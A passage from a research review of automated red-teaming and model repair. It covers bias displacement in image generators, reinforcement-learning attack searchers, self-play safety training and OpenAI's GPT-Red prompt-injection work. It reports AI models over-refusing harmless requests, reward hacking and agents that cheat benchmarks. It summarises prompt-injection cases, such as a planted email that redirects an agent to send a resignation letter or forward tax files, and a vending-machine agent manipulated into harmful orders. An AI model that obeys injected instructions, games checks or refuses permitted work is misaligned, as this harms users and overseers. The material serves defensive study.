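effect of fixing x on y = w_y(before) − w_y(after)

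where w_y is the Wasserstein distance between the generator's distribution for bias y and the target. They scale it so that 0 means no bias and 1 means complete bias. A positive effect brings y closer to its target, and a negative one takes it further away.

By this measure, the fix improved the gender ratio in Sagar and colleagues' pictures. The distance from an even split was about 0.25 before the fix, when men made up 62% of the pictures, and about 0.07 after it, when they made up 54%, so the effect of the fix on gender is about +0.17. The same calculation for age or ethnicity would have shown whether the fix had side effects on them.

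Shukla and colleagues looked for such side effects in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same model. They used an existing method, ITI-GEN, to correct eight biases separately in pictures of people in 26 occupations. The biases were in gender, age, ethnicity, disability, body type, clothing, emotion and environment. The bias they were correcting fell in most cases, but other biases got worse in over 29% of cases.

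This is better evidence of displacement than a change in the leading failure, because it compares the same biases before and after each fix. But the 29% is hard to interpret without knowing how much a bias had to increase to be counted as worse. The measurements typically used 48 pictures per prompt, and with so few, the measured share of women can easily differ by ten percentage points between two batches from the same model. If every small increase counted, chance alone would produce many increases.

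Some side effects have an obvious cause. When Shukla and colleagues asked for athletes of different ethnicities, the South Asian athletes were mostly men, so correcting the ethnic balance made the gender balance worse, with an effect of −0.40. Side effects can also be helpful. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, librarians in informal clothes looked happier, so varying their clothes also produced a wider range of emotions, with an effect of +0.31.

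Developers can estimate these effects before changing the model. For example, they can ask it for equal numbers of pictures of each ethnicity and see how the gender balance changes. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.65 with the effects that Shukla and colleagues measured after using ITI-GEN, so they are a useful warning but don't replace checking the repaired model. They also depend on the model used to identify what the pictures show. When the team deliberately made 5% of that model's answers wrong, the estimated effects changed by 10%.

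The choice of target can reverse a result. In one test, the team replaced the even split with the distribution in 48 real photographs of computer programmers, who mostly wore informal clothes. For Kandinsky, another image generator, the estimated effect of correcting clothing bias on clothing was +0.88 with the even split as the target and −0.79 with the photographs. The pictures were just as varied, but they were now judged by how closely their mix of clothing matched the photographs. Anyone who claims that a fix has reduced bias therefore needs to state the target.

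### Repeating the loop

Sagar and colleagues respond to displacement by repeating the process. A user who is unhappy with the new peaks can select them and fine-tune again. The team also counts moving failures to unlikely conditions as success, and does not aim to eliminate every failure.

Moving failures to new conditions is reasonable if those conditions are less likely. For a car in a tropical city, exchanging failures in rain for the same number in snow would be a great improvement. In the Stable Diffusion experiment, however, nothing suggests that users ask for a distinctive scientist in a corporate office less often than for a distinctive artist in a research center.

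The argument also assumes that repeating the loop eventually produces an acceptable result. The paper's evidence for this is discouraging, since fine-tuning T5 "again and again" kept changing the leading failure. The team also cautions that a single round may not shift failures to where the user wants them, and that fine-tuning on many text changes at once can give the searcher high rewards, which means more failures.

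A simple model shows how the loop could go on indefinitely. Let Fₜ be the number of failures per 1,000 representative requests after round t. If each round removes a fraction a of the current failures and causes b new ones, then

Fₜ₊₁ = (1 − a) · Fₜ + b

and the number approaches b/a. Suppose a model starts with 100 failures and each round removes 30% of them. If each round also causes 12 new failures, the total falls to 82, then 69, and gradually approaches 40. But if each round causes 30 new failures, the total stays at 100 however long the developers continue. In both cases, the searcher could report a new leading failure after every round, and the developers would see the old one disappear each time.

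Developers therefore need to track total failures to tell whether the loop is converging. After each round, they could run the model on the same representative sample of requests, kept out of fine-tuning. They should also replay the failures from all earlier rounds. If failures fixed in the first round return in the third, the loop may be cycling through the same failures. Training a searcher from scratch after each round, with the same budget, would help find failures that the sample is too small to catch.

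Shukla and colleagues tested an algorithm, InterMit, that tracks part of this. The user chooses several biases and gives each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. InterMit stops once the weighted average of the bias scores is below 0.35. Until then, it corrects the bias whose correction should reduce the chosen biases most, generates new pictures and measures again. In one example, the average fell from 0.98 to 0.50 and then to 0.19, partly because varying the surroundings also made the clothing more varied.

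With Stable Diffusion 1.4, InterMit left an average bias of 0.33, compared with 0.52 for ITI-GEN. It corrected an average of 2.38 biases to deal with the 3.15 that the team had selected. Its pictures also scored higher on quality, at 0.82 against 0.73. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ITI-GEN, because it is built to handle at most three biases at once and the team overrode this limit to test it on up to five.

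Repeatedly fixing and measuring can converge quickly when the list of possible failures is short and fixed in advance. InterMit changes only the prompt, so, unlike fine-tuning, it can't damage the model's responses to other prompts. But its stopping rule can hide a shift from one bias to another. If two equally weighted biases start at 0.90 and 0.50, and a correction changes them to 0.10 and 0.55, the average drops from 0.70 to 0.325 and the algorithm stops, even though the second bias has got worse. Requiring that no bias end up higher than it started would prevent this.

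### Searching a repaired image generator again

A full test of whether a fix moves failures would mean searching an image generator for failures, fine-tuning it on some of them and searching it again without limiting the second search to a few known biases. Liang and colleagues searched again after repairing a model, but it was a language model. In the closest 2025 studies of image generators, Shukla and colleagues measure again after the fix but don't search for new kinds of failure, and Chen and colleagues search very widely but don't repair anything.

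The tree search that Chen and colleagues use could serve as the second search. Its top layer alone covers 758 things. At 25 pictures each, that makes 18,950 pictures, which would take just under eight hours at the speed Sagar and colleagues report. Running this layer before and after a fix aimed at, say, screwdrivers would show whether the generator had become worse at drawing any of the other 757 things. Some would appear to get worse by chance, so the developers would also need to run the layer twice on the original model and see how many results change.

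Comparing the total number of failures in the tree before and after a fix would be misleading, because a better generator gives the search more combinations to test. If a fix enables the generator to draw a screwdriver, the search goes on to test combinations such as red screwdrivers and wooden screwdrivers. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the search tested an average of about 226 combinations with one attribute for each thing the generator could draw, and 84% of them failed. Fixing one thing would therefore remove one failure from the total and add about 190, even though the generator probably couldn't draw those combinations before either. To avoid this, developers would have to test the same combinations both times.

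A fixed set of prompts avoids the problem. *FineGRAIN* (2025) divides the failures of image generators into 27 modes, based on an analysis of user complaints, and provides 25 to 30 handwritten prompts for each. For each generator tested, people labelled whether the failure was present in five pictures per prompt. At that rate, running the whole set on a repaired generator would take about 3,400 to 4,100 pictures. Developers who had fixed one mode could then check the other 26. These modes come from complaints, so they are more likely to matter to users than arbitrary combinations of words.

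It can detect that failures have moved only if they moved into modes on its list. If developers use it after every round of fine-tuning, they may also start choosing fixes that do well on its prompts, which would make it less informative about everything else. It is harder to tailor fixes to a new search, if the searcher is free to try inputs that played no part in choosing the fix.

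## Whether a fix covers failures the search did not find

No search finds every failure, so a fix is much more useful if it also works on untested inputs. The premise of training a target model on a sample of failures is that it learns a general rule and not just the sample. In the earlier equation for the effect of a fix, g is the fraction of undiscovered failures that the fix removes. Suppose, as before, that the search finds 30 of 100 failures and the fix removes 24 of them. Then 76 failures remain if g is 0, but if g is one half, the fix removes another 35 and 41 remain.

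### Learning the rule or the style

The developers of the chatbot that gave out real phone numbers could fine-tune it on the failing questions, paired with replies that contain no number. If every question was a version of "What is your phone number?", the chatbot could learn to withhold numbers only when asked that way, and still give one to a user who asks how to call it. It could also learn too broad a rule, such as refusing every question that mentions phones, and fail to help someone whose phone is broken.

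A fix may not cover failures the search did not find, because a searcher often writes in a recognisable style and the target model can do well in training by learning that style. Suppose the training data contain 100 attacks and 100 harmless questions, and a particular phrase appears in 95 of the attacks but none of the harmless questions. A rule that refuses whenever the phrase appears handles 195 of the 200 examples correctly. If only 5% of attacks from other sources contain the phrase, the rule stops only 5% of them.

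A fix may cover failures the search did not find, because many failures share a cause, and varied examples make that cause easier for the model to learn than any one phrase. If the questions about phone numbers differ in wording, length and topic, the request for a number is the main thing they have in common. Harmless questions in the searcher's style also help, because they keep the model from treating the style itself as a sign of a harmful question.

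The same attacks can work on different models, which suggests that the failures share causes. Lee and colleagues trained a searcher against Llama 2 to sample questions in proportion to their reward. They then tried its questions on GPT-4o, and on average 65% succeeded. Two models from different companies are unlikely to fail on the same questions by accident. A shared cause makes a general fix possible, but the target model may still learn a narrow one.

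### Attacks from another searcher

Lee and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2b-it, a small chatbot from Google. They generated 1,024 questions with each of six searchers and told the chatbot to refuse each question. They then used LoRA to fine-tune six copies of the chatbot, each on one searcher's questions and the refusals to them, and tried every searcher's attacks on every copy. The table shows the share of attacks that led to a reply the classifier judged toxic. Before fine-tuning, the attacks from the full two-stage searcher succeeded 85% of the time.

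| Source of the training questions | Its own attacks, before | Its own attacks, after | Two-stage attacks, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of known toxic questions | 4% or 15% | 0.5% | 92% |
| Prompting with five examples | 18% or 27% | 15% | 83% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% | 81% |
| Proportional sampling, first stage only | 12% | 11% | 88% |
| Proportional sampling, both stages | 85% | 4% | 4% |

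The paper gives two different starting rates for each of the first two sources. The table here omits the searcher with a novelty reward. That searcher found no successful attacks, and some of its published results match the original chatbot's to two decimal places.

The copy trained on two-stage attacks also resisted the other searchers' attacks. First-stage attacks succeeded against it 0.7% of the time, down from 12%, and attacks from prompting with examples succeeded 1.7% of the time. Every other copy still failed on more than 80% of the two-stage attacks.

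Lee and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the two-stage questions. The plain reinforcement learning row supports their explanation, because that searcher wrote almost the same question every time, and fine-tuning stopped that question from working but did little against others. But the first-stage questions were varied too, and they barely helped. Only about 118 of those 1,024 questions had provoked a toxic reply, compared with about 872 of the two-stage ones, so most of them taught the chatbot to refuse questions it was already handling safely. The copy trained on them hardly improved even against the searcher that wrote them, which suggests weak training more than a failure to generalise. Training each copy on the same number of successful attacks would separate the effect of variety from the effect of the success rate.

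This was a held-out test, but the searchers that produced the attacks had much in common. All six start from GPT-2, a small language model. Five first trained on the same 3,003 toxic questions, and the sixth took its examples from the collections those questions came from. Lee and colleagues did not train a new searcher against the repaired chatbot. A stronger searcher might well have found more failures, since replacing GPT-2 with a larger model raised the success rate against another chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, from 81% to 93%.

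The repair hardly changed the chatbot's usefulness. Its scores on six standard tests stayed within about 1.1 percentage points of the original's, although the school mathematics test could hardly show a loss because the original solved only 0.8% of the problems. The team did not test whether the repaired chatbot refuses harmless requests, which is a serious gap because the fine-tuning data consisted entirely of refusals.

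### From repeated rounds to self-play

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful once the target model has learned to resist it. An early response was to train in rounds, as in *MART* (multi-round automatic red-teaming, 2023). *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence as training the searcher, training the target model on the searcher's attacks, and repeating until the results settle. It calls this approach inefficient and potentially unstable. Recent research has largely replaced rounds with self-play, which trains both models at once.

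Liu and colleagues compared their self-play method, which trains one language model in both roles, with training on a fixed set of attacks. They used Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, and mixed ordinary conversation into both kinds of training. The first four rows show attack success rates, which here means the share of hostile prompts that led to a harmful reply.

| Test | Original | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
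|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, hostile prompts | 74% | 51% | 37% |
| WildGuardTest, hostile prompts | 17% | 12% | 8% |
| HarmBench, hostile prompts | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| DAN, hostile prompts | 22% | 10% | 11% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts answered | 96% | 97% | 96% |

Training on fixed attacks gave the target model some protection against prompts from other sources, but much less than its training results implied. The model became almost perfectly harmless on the training attacks, yet half of the hostile WildJailbreak prompts still worked. Liu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. Self-play did better on three of the four prompt collections, but it also used about 50% more training samples, which may explain part of its lead.

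These tests were held out, and most used attacks from different sources than the search did. The exception is WildJailbreak, which supplied both the searcher's starting prompts (its plain requests) and the test prompts (its disguised ones). This overlap probably doesn't explain the advantage of self-play, which also did better on the tests without it. Compared with fixed attacks, self-play cut the attack success rate by 26% on WildJailbreak, 34% on WildGuardTest and 24% on HarmBench.

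Testing with a different classifier from the one used in training is also important, because a target model can learn to exploit the blind spots of the classifier that grades it. Liu and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B with a second classifier and used the first to grade the tests that need a classifier. This version did better than the original self-play version on 8 of 11 safety measures, so the gains do not seem to depend on using the same classifier for training and testing.

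Self-play probably helps because it keeps the attacks varied. A searcher trained against a fixed target used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while the self-play searcher used its most common tactic in no more than 30%. The effective number of tactics, which gives little weight to rarely used ones, was 1.9 with the fixed target and 4.6 with self-play. But the classification includes 35 tactics, so the target model still practised mainly against a small share of them.

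### How much an improving searcher adds

Paulus and colleagues use separate models for the searcher and the target because they argue that a model able to write harmful attacks can't also be a safe chatbot. They also changed the searcher's goal, so that it wins if the target answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A searcher that wins whenever the target gives a bad reply can win by making the target produce gibberish. A judge model compares two replies and picks the better one, which they consider more reliable than scoring each reply separately.

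They used Qwen2.5-7B to test how much the improving searcher and the paired comparison each contribute. In one version, the searcher learned to produce text in the right format but never got better at attacking. In another, the searcher improved as usual but the judge scored replies one at a time. The figures are again the share of hostile prompts that led to a harmful reply.

| Test | Original | Searcher does not improve | Replies scored singly | Full method |
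|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 5.1% | 14.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 30.8% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 15.0% | 20.7% | 10.3% |

Training against the searcher that did not improve achieved 82% to 99% of the full method's reduction. That searcher still wrote new versions of the prompts throughout training, so the target model was not trained on a fixed list. Fresh prompts and a good judge therefore seem to account for most of the generalisation, with an improving searcher adding less. Developers may be able to get much of the benefit without training a searcher.

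These tests are also held out, and their starting prompts come from WildJailbreak. The full method left the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, unchanged at 71.8%. On three tests of instruction-following and conversation, the model improved on two and did slightly worse on the other.

Using GPT-4o as the judge, Paulus and colleagues also retested the Qwen2.5-7B model that Liu and colleagues had published. They confirmed a large improvement on HarmBench, where the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 31.6% before self-play to 16.8% after it. On DAN, the share was 36.3% both before and after, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a fall from 39% to 22%. A gain measured with one judge and test procedure can evidently disappear when either is changed.

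*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge as well. It updates the searcher, the target model and the judge in turn, so it keeps some of the structure of the older rounds. The searcher started from 200 harmful requests in HarmBench, and the held-out tests came from four other public collections. After ten rounds, attack success against Qwen3-14B fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024 and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench.

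They did not train a comparable target model on fixed attacks, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from self-play. When they trained the searcher without updating the other two models, its attacks were much less varied, with a diversity score of 0.16 instead of 0.59. This agrees with the results of Liu and colleagues. Even after training, their smallest judge put only 56% of replies in the right one of three categories, compared with 98% for the largest, so a small target model may learn from many wrong grades.

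### Fixes that cover too much

A low attack success rate is evidence that a model has learned a useful general rule only if the model still answers harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would also resist every attack. Liu and colleagues report an extreme example in which LLM-LAT, an existing defence, made Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly harmless but reduced the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered from 92% to 0.4%.

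Self-play can have a milder version of this problem. WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts that resemble attacks. After self-play training by Paulus and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B answered 94% of these prompts, down from 100%, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 70%, down from 99%. Llama improved slightly on the harmless prompts in XSTest, from 84% to 88%, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the drop on WildJailbreak.

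Whether this trade-off is good depends on who uses the model. Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000 requests that look like attacks, but only 100 are attacks and the other 900 are harmless. At the rates for Llama on WildJailbreak, the original model answers about 59 attacks and refuses about 11 harmless requests, a total of 70 failures. The repaired model answers about 6 attacks but refuses about 271 harmless requests, a total of 277 failures. The repair is still worthwhile if answering an attack does much more harm than refusing a harmless request.

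Liu and colleagues report a smaller loss for Llama, which answered 98% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts before training and 94% after. They found that private reasoning before each reply was essential for this model, since a version without it answered only 53%. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama with Liu and colleagues' code, it answered 73%. The loss varies widely with the details of training, so developers would need to measure it for each model they repair.

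Self-play training can also make a model worse at ordinary conversation. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B by self-play alone, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow everyday instructions, fell from 37% to 21%. Mixing in ordinary conversation brought it back to 38%, but attacks from WildJailbreak then succeeded 37% of the time instead of 27%. Self-play alone apparently achieved some of its protection by sacrificing the model's general quality.

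Tan and colleagues give the target model a reward of 1 for a safe and helpful reply, 0 for a plain refusal and −1 for an unsafe reply. This should discourage blanket refusal, but all the searcher's starting requests were harmful, so the training did not deliberately include harmless ones. The model lost little on tests of mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following, where the largest fall was 2.2 percentage points. But these tests contain few requests that look like attacks, and the team ran no test designed to measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

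### Automated repairs of known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study published with Anthropic, tested generalisation on a wider range of failures. (This is Chen Yueh-Han, not the Chen of *Failure Atlas*.) The researchers started with ten known failures instead of searching for new ones. They chose widely studied failures that a deployed model could plausibly have, including deception, prompt injection, unsupported claims and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief).

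For each failure, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test data. An evaluator measured each repaired model on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

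closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and 20% on the other, it scores √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%. If it makes no progress on one of them, it scores zero. This measure rewards a broad repair more than a large gain on a single benchmark.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). Chen and colleagues judged held-out success on one further benchmark per failure, which the agents never saw. The top method beat the original model on this benchmark for all ten failures, but the standard is modest because any improvement counts as a success.

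They also used Petri, which Anthropic describes as an open-source tool that simulates hostile scenarios over several turns. The repaired models did better for almost every failure and conversation length. For this test, the team had picked whichever of the leading methods had the best held-out score. They did not use Petri to choose, so it provides a fairly independent check. The same training methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

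When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. This fits the argument for varied examples, since a method that must improve results on several differently built benchmarks can't rely on the format of any one of them. The team flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, including ten whose training data copied a benchmark's format. None of the ten ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted.

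A repair for sycophancy that works on a new test of sycophancy has generalised within a known failure. This is little evidence about failures that nobody has named, and Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as the first of three ways automated repair could go wrong. Without a benchmark for a failure, the agents have no score to improve. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, earlier presented an agent that reduced sycophancy and political bias, which researchers also already knew to look for.

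The main experiments rejected methods that clearly reduced knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction-following, but did not check for over-refusal, as later runs on larger models did. In one of these later runs, Claude Sonnet 5 created about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising results on Petri, which also supplied the final score, so this run is weaker evidence of generalisation than the experiments on small models.

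### Attackers who adapt

The strongest objection to all these tests comes from Nasr and colleagues (2025), who found that defences that had passed static tests often failed against attackers who adapted to those defences. Searching again after the fix can address this objection because the search can adapt to the fix, whereas the attacks on a held-out list don't change.

Liu et al. and Paulus et al. each used existing attack programs to search for new attacks on their repaired models. These programs don't use reinforcement learning, but they adjust their attacks to the model they are attacking. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which each program got a harmful reply.

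| Study and target model | Attack program | Original model | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | PAIR | 22% | 11% |
| | AutoDAN | 17% | 11% |
| | X-Teaming | 76% | 66% |
| Paulus and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR | 45% | 7% |
| | TAP | 49% | 10% |
| | GCG | 62% | 25% |

Self-play partly answers the objection. If the repaired models had only learned to recognise old attacks, programs that started a new search should have succeeded about as often as before. Most succeeded much less often, especially in the second study.

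The protection was weaker against attacks that differed in kind from those in training. Two thirds of X-Teaming's attacks still worked. X-Teaming spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, while the self-play searcher sent a single message. GCG produces text that people can't read. Paulus and colleagues deliberately left such attacks out of training and suggest a separate filter against them.

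An attacker can also try one program after another. Against the repaired Qwen2.5-7B, an attacker with GCG, PAIR and TAP would get a harmful reply to between 25% and 43% of requests. The figure is 25% if GCG succeeded on every request that PAIR or TAP did, and 43% if no two programs succeeded on the same request. The same model's figure on the fixed HarmBench test was 4.7%, so a held-out test can greatly understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

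Even these searches may be too easy to withstand. Paulus and colleagues ran the three programs with their default settings, while a determined attacker would study the defence and design an attack for it. They also tried their own searcher, which obtained a harmful reply within ten attempts for 56% of requests to the original model and 11% of requests to the repaired one. But this searcher and the target model had trained together and adapted to each other. A harder test would freeze the finished target model and train a new searcher against it from scratch, with at least as much computing power as the defence had used. Neither team reports such a test. It would also show how close training had come to the equilibrium at which Liu and colleagues' safety guarantee applies, because at that equilibrium a new searcher should be unable to find any message that gets an unsafe reply.

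## Training deployed agents on attacks found by reinforcement learning

OpenAI has used searchers trained by reinforcement learning to protect its products, mainly against prompt injections. The targets are agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser or an email account. For example, an attacker could send the user an email with instructions for the agent to forward the user's tax documents. If the user then asks the agent to summarize unread emails, the agent reads this one and may follow the instructions.

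Prompt injection suits the method unusually well. A program can often detect the failure from the agent's actions, such as sending a file to the attacker's address, so the searcher has fewer scoring errors to exploit than it would with a toxicity classifier. A single failure can do serious damage, because an agent may be able to send money or delete files. The attacker also chooses the input, so a failure can be worth fixing even if ordinary users would almost never trigger it.

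### The ChatGPT Atlas update

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser, in October 2025. In its agent mode, a model reads web pages, clicks and types for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a security update the company made that December after its own searcher found a new class of attacks.

The searcher is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack the browser agent. Before it finalizes an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which returns the private reasoning and actions the agent would produce after reading it. The searcher then revises the draft and tries again. Outside attackers can't see this reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find new attacks before they do.

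OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because an attack may need a long chain of actions, with a reward only at the end. The searcher steered the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, it planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

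When the searcher finds a new class of attacks, OpenAI trains the agent on them, prioritizing those that currently succeed. It released one model retrained this way to all Atlas users. It also uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model, and can add real attackers' techniques to the search.

The post gives no attack success rate before or after the update. The update changed both the model and its safeguards, so even a large drop would not have shown how much the retraining contributed. The post does show that the whole loop can run in a product, and that the search found attack strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human tests or in outside reports.

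Some security experts doubt that this addresses the underlying problem. In Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, says that automated searches can catch obvious failures but leave it unclear what an agent may do and whose instructions it should follow. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had also warned that developers may never fully prevent these attacks. OpenAI agrees that a complete solution is unlikely and compares prompt injection to online scams. They therefore disagree about whether the remaining risk is low enough for everyday use, which is hard to judge without a success rate.

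### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI published a much fuller account in July 2026. Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red, their searcher, from the weights of GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and they describe it as the largest safety training run that anyone has documented. One round of training goes as follows:

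1. The system picks a task, such as research on the web, and one of several defending models.
2. It picks a place for the attack, usually the output of a tool, and a goal, such as getting the defender to send a secret key to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises the draft. It then submits one final attack.
4. Filters reject attacks that a real attacker could not have carried out.
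5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting it and completing the task. The training algorithm then updates both.

GPT-Red can change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace or alter. The team built these exercises from tasks OpenAI already used to train its models, including web browsing, email, calendars and programming. In some exercises, GPT-Red must put the attack in a picture.

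The trial runs in step 3 make the search more efficient. In an experiment with an untrained searcher, revising one attack over several queries succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

Using several defenders also helps keep the searcher from repeating similar attacks, a problem that affects many searchers. When the team trained the searcher against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. An attack that works on one defender in a varied group may fail on another, so the searcher has to look for each one's weaknesses. In a test with nine defenders, the attacks it found for one often failed on the others.

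The team also trained the searcher against a fixed defender. This searcher was better against that defender, worse against others, and more likely to repeat itself. In self-play, later versions of the searcher were almost always better than earlier ones at attacking every version of the defender, so they had not forgotten old attacks while learning new ones.

### How well GPT-Red finds attacks

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people using scenarios from a public competition in which people tried to attack AI agents (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It rebuilt the scenarios and had GPT-Red write new attacks against GPT-5.1. In a post about the project, OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

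Some of this lead comes from the trial runs. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it could not test its attacks and much better when it could. GPT-Red did better still. The team cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is stronger evidence that the failures are real than any classifier score, because the agent took the harmful actions.

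### What changed in GPT-5.6

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. The results cover both direct injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and indirect ones, which reach the model through a tool.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| New direct attacks by GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded against Sol |
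| New indirect attacks by GPT-Red, in the competition's scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Strong attacks, task sets and a whole domain that OpenAI kept out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| One hard class of direct attacks | The model resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | No confirmed success |

The third row looks much worse than the second, but it comes from a harder test. The second row averages over everything GPT-Red tried, including weak attempts, while the third uses attacks that had already succeeded against other models. A developer who quoted only the average would overstate how well the model handles the best attacks.

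The first two rows report renewed searches, the strongest of the laboratory tests described earlier, in which GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks on the finished model. The tests left out the safeguards that surround the model in a product, so a real attacker would face additional obstacles.

However, OpenAI finished training GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5 before using it to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks, but a new searcher trained from scratch against GPT-5.6 might find weaknesses that GPT-Red does not test for.

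OpenAI had already used earlier searchers, weaker than GPT-Red, in training its previous models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in one of OpenAI's standard tests, but GPT-Red still found attacks that worked on it. There is no obvious reason to expect GPT-5.6 to resist the next generation of searcher any better.

The hard class in the fourth row raises a similar problem. The attacks came from a searcher that had specialised in that class. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered the class, so GPT-5.6 had probably seen similar attacks in training. The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% suggests that training can almost eliminate a known weakness, but it is little evidence about unknown ones.

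The attacks were new to GPT-5.6 and came from people rather than from the searcher that helped train it. But nobody had adapted them to GPT-5.6, whereas the competitors would presumably have done so if their first attempts had failed.

### Separating the attacks from other changes

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how often successive models resisted known indirect attacks in two tests. The first covers attacks through connectors, which are links to outside services such as email. The second uses stronger attacks, aimed at web search and at the functions an agent can call. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many ways besides its training on attacks found by reinforcement learning.

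| Model | Connectors | Search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

The largest improvement on connectors came with GPT-5.2. It is unclear whether trained searchers caused it, because OpenAI's two accounts conflict. The GPT-Red paper says that OpenAI trained models on attacks from earlier searchers as early as GPT-5.2, while the accompanying post says it did so from GPT-5.3 onwards. If the post is right, most of the gain on connectors came before OpenAI used the method in production.

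Results on the harder test are more encouraging. Resistance rose by 14.5 percentage points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, and by another 34.2 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol. We would expect such gains if stronger searchers were helping, but better reasoning or other safety training could also produce them.

The connector test can no longer show improvement. In an August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a score of 100% for a new version of Sol in ChatGPT, the same as for an earlier GPT-5.5 model. A model could become much more or less resistant to new attacks and still score 100%.

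Wallace and colleagues isolated the effect of the attacker in a smaller experiment. They trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a language model with fixed weights, the same model with the ability to test and revise its attacks, and a model that improved through self-play. They then measured resistance to direct attacks left out of training. The model trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant.

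This result is clearer evidence for training the searcher than the experiment by Paulus and colleagues, in which a searcher that did not improve achieved most of the benefit. The two results are compatible, because fresh attacks from a fixed searcher may be enough for a model that fails often, while a model that already resists ordinary attacks needs attacks from a better searcher. But the OpenAI experiment covered only direct attacks on a smaller model, so it doesn't show how much GPT-Red improved GPT-5.6.

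OpenAI's split between training and test attacks also counts in its favour. For one test, the team measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For another, they left every programming task out of training, then tested whether the model could apply what it had learned from browsing and email to programming. These splits reduce the risk that GPT-5.6 merely memorised its training examples. It may still have learned GPT-Red's style, because GPT-Red wrote both the training and the test attacks.

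The gain also seems limited to the kind of failure the searcher looked for. The system card reports that Sol is about as good as its recent predecessors at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful help from a model that should refuse. This is not surprising, because GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injections, but it is evidence against the hope that training on one kind of attack makes a model robust in general.

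### Whether the agent still follows legitimate instructions

For an agent, over-refusal can mean ignoring instructions that the user wants it to follow. For example, an agent that treats every instruction in a file as an attack will fail when a user asks for help installing a program and points it to a file of instructions.

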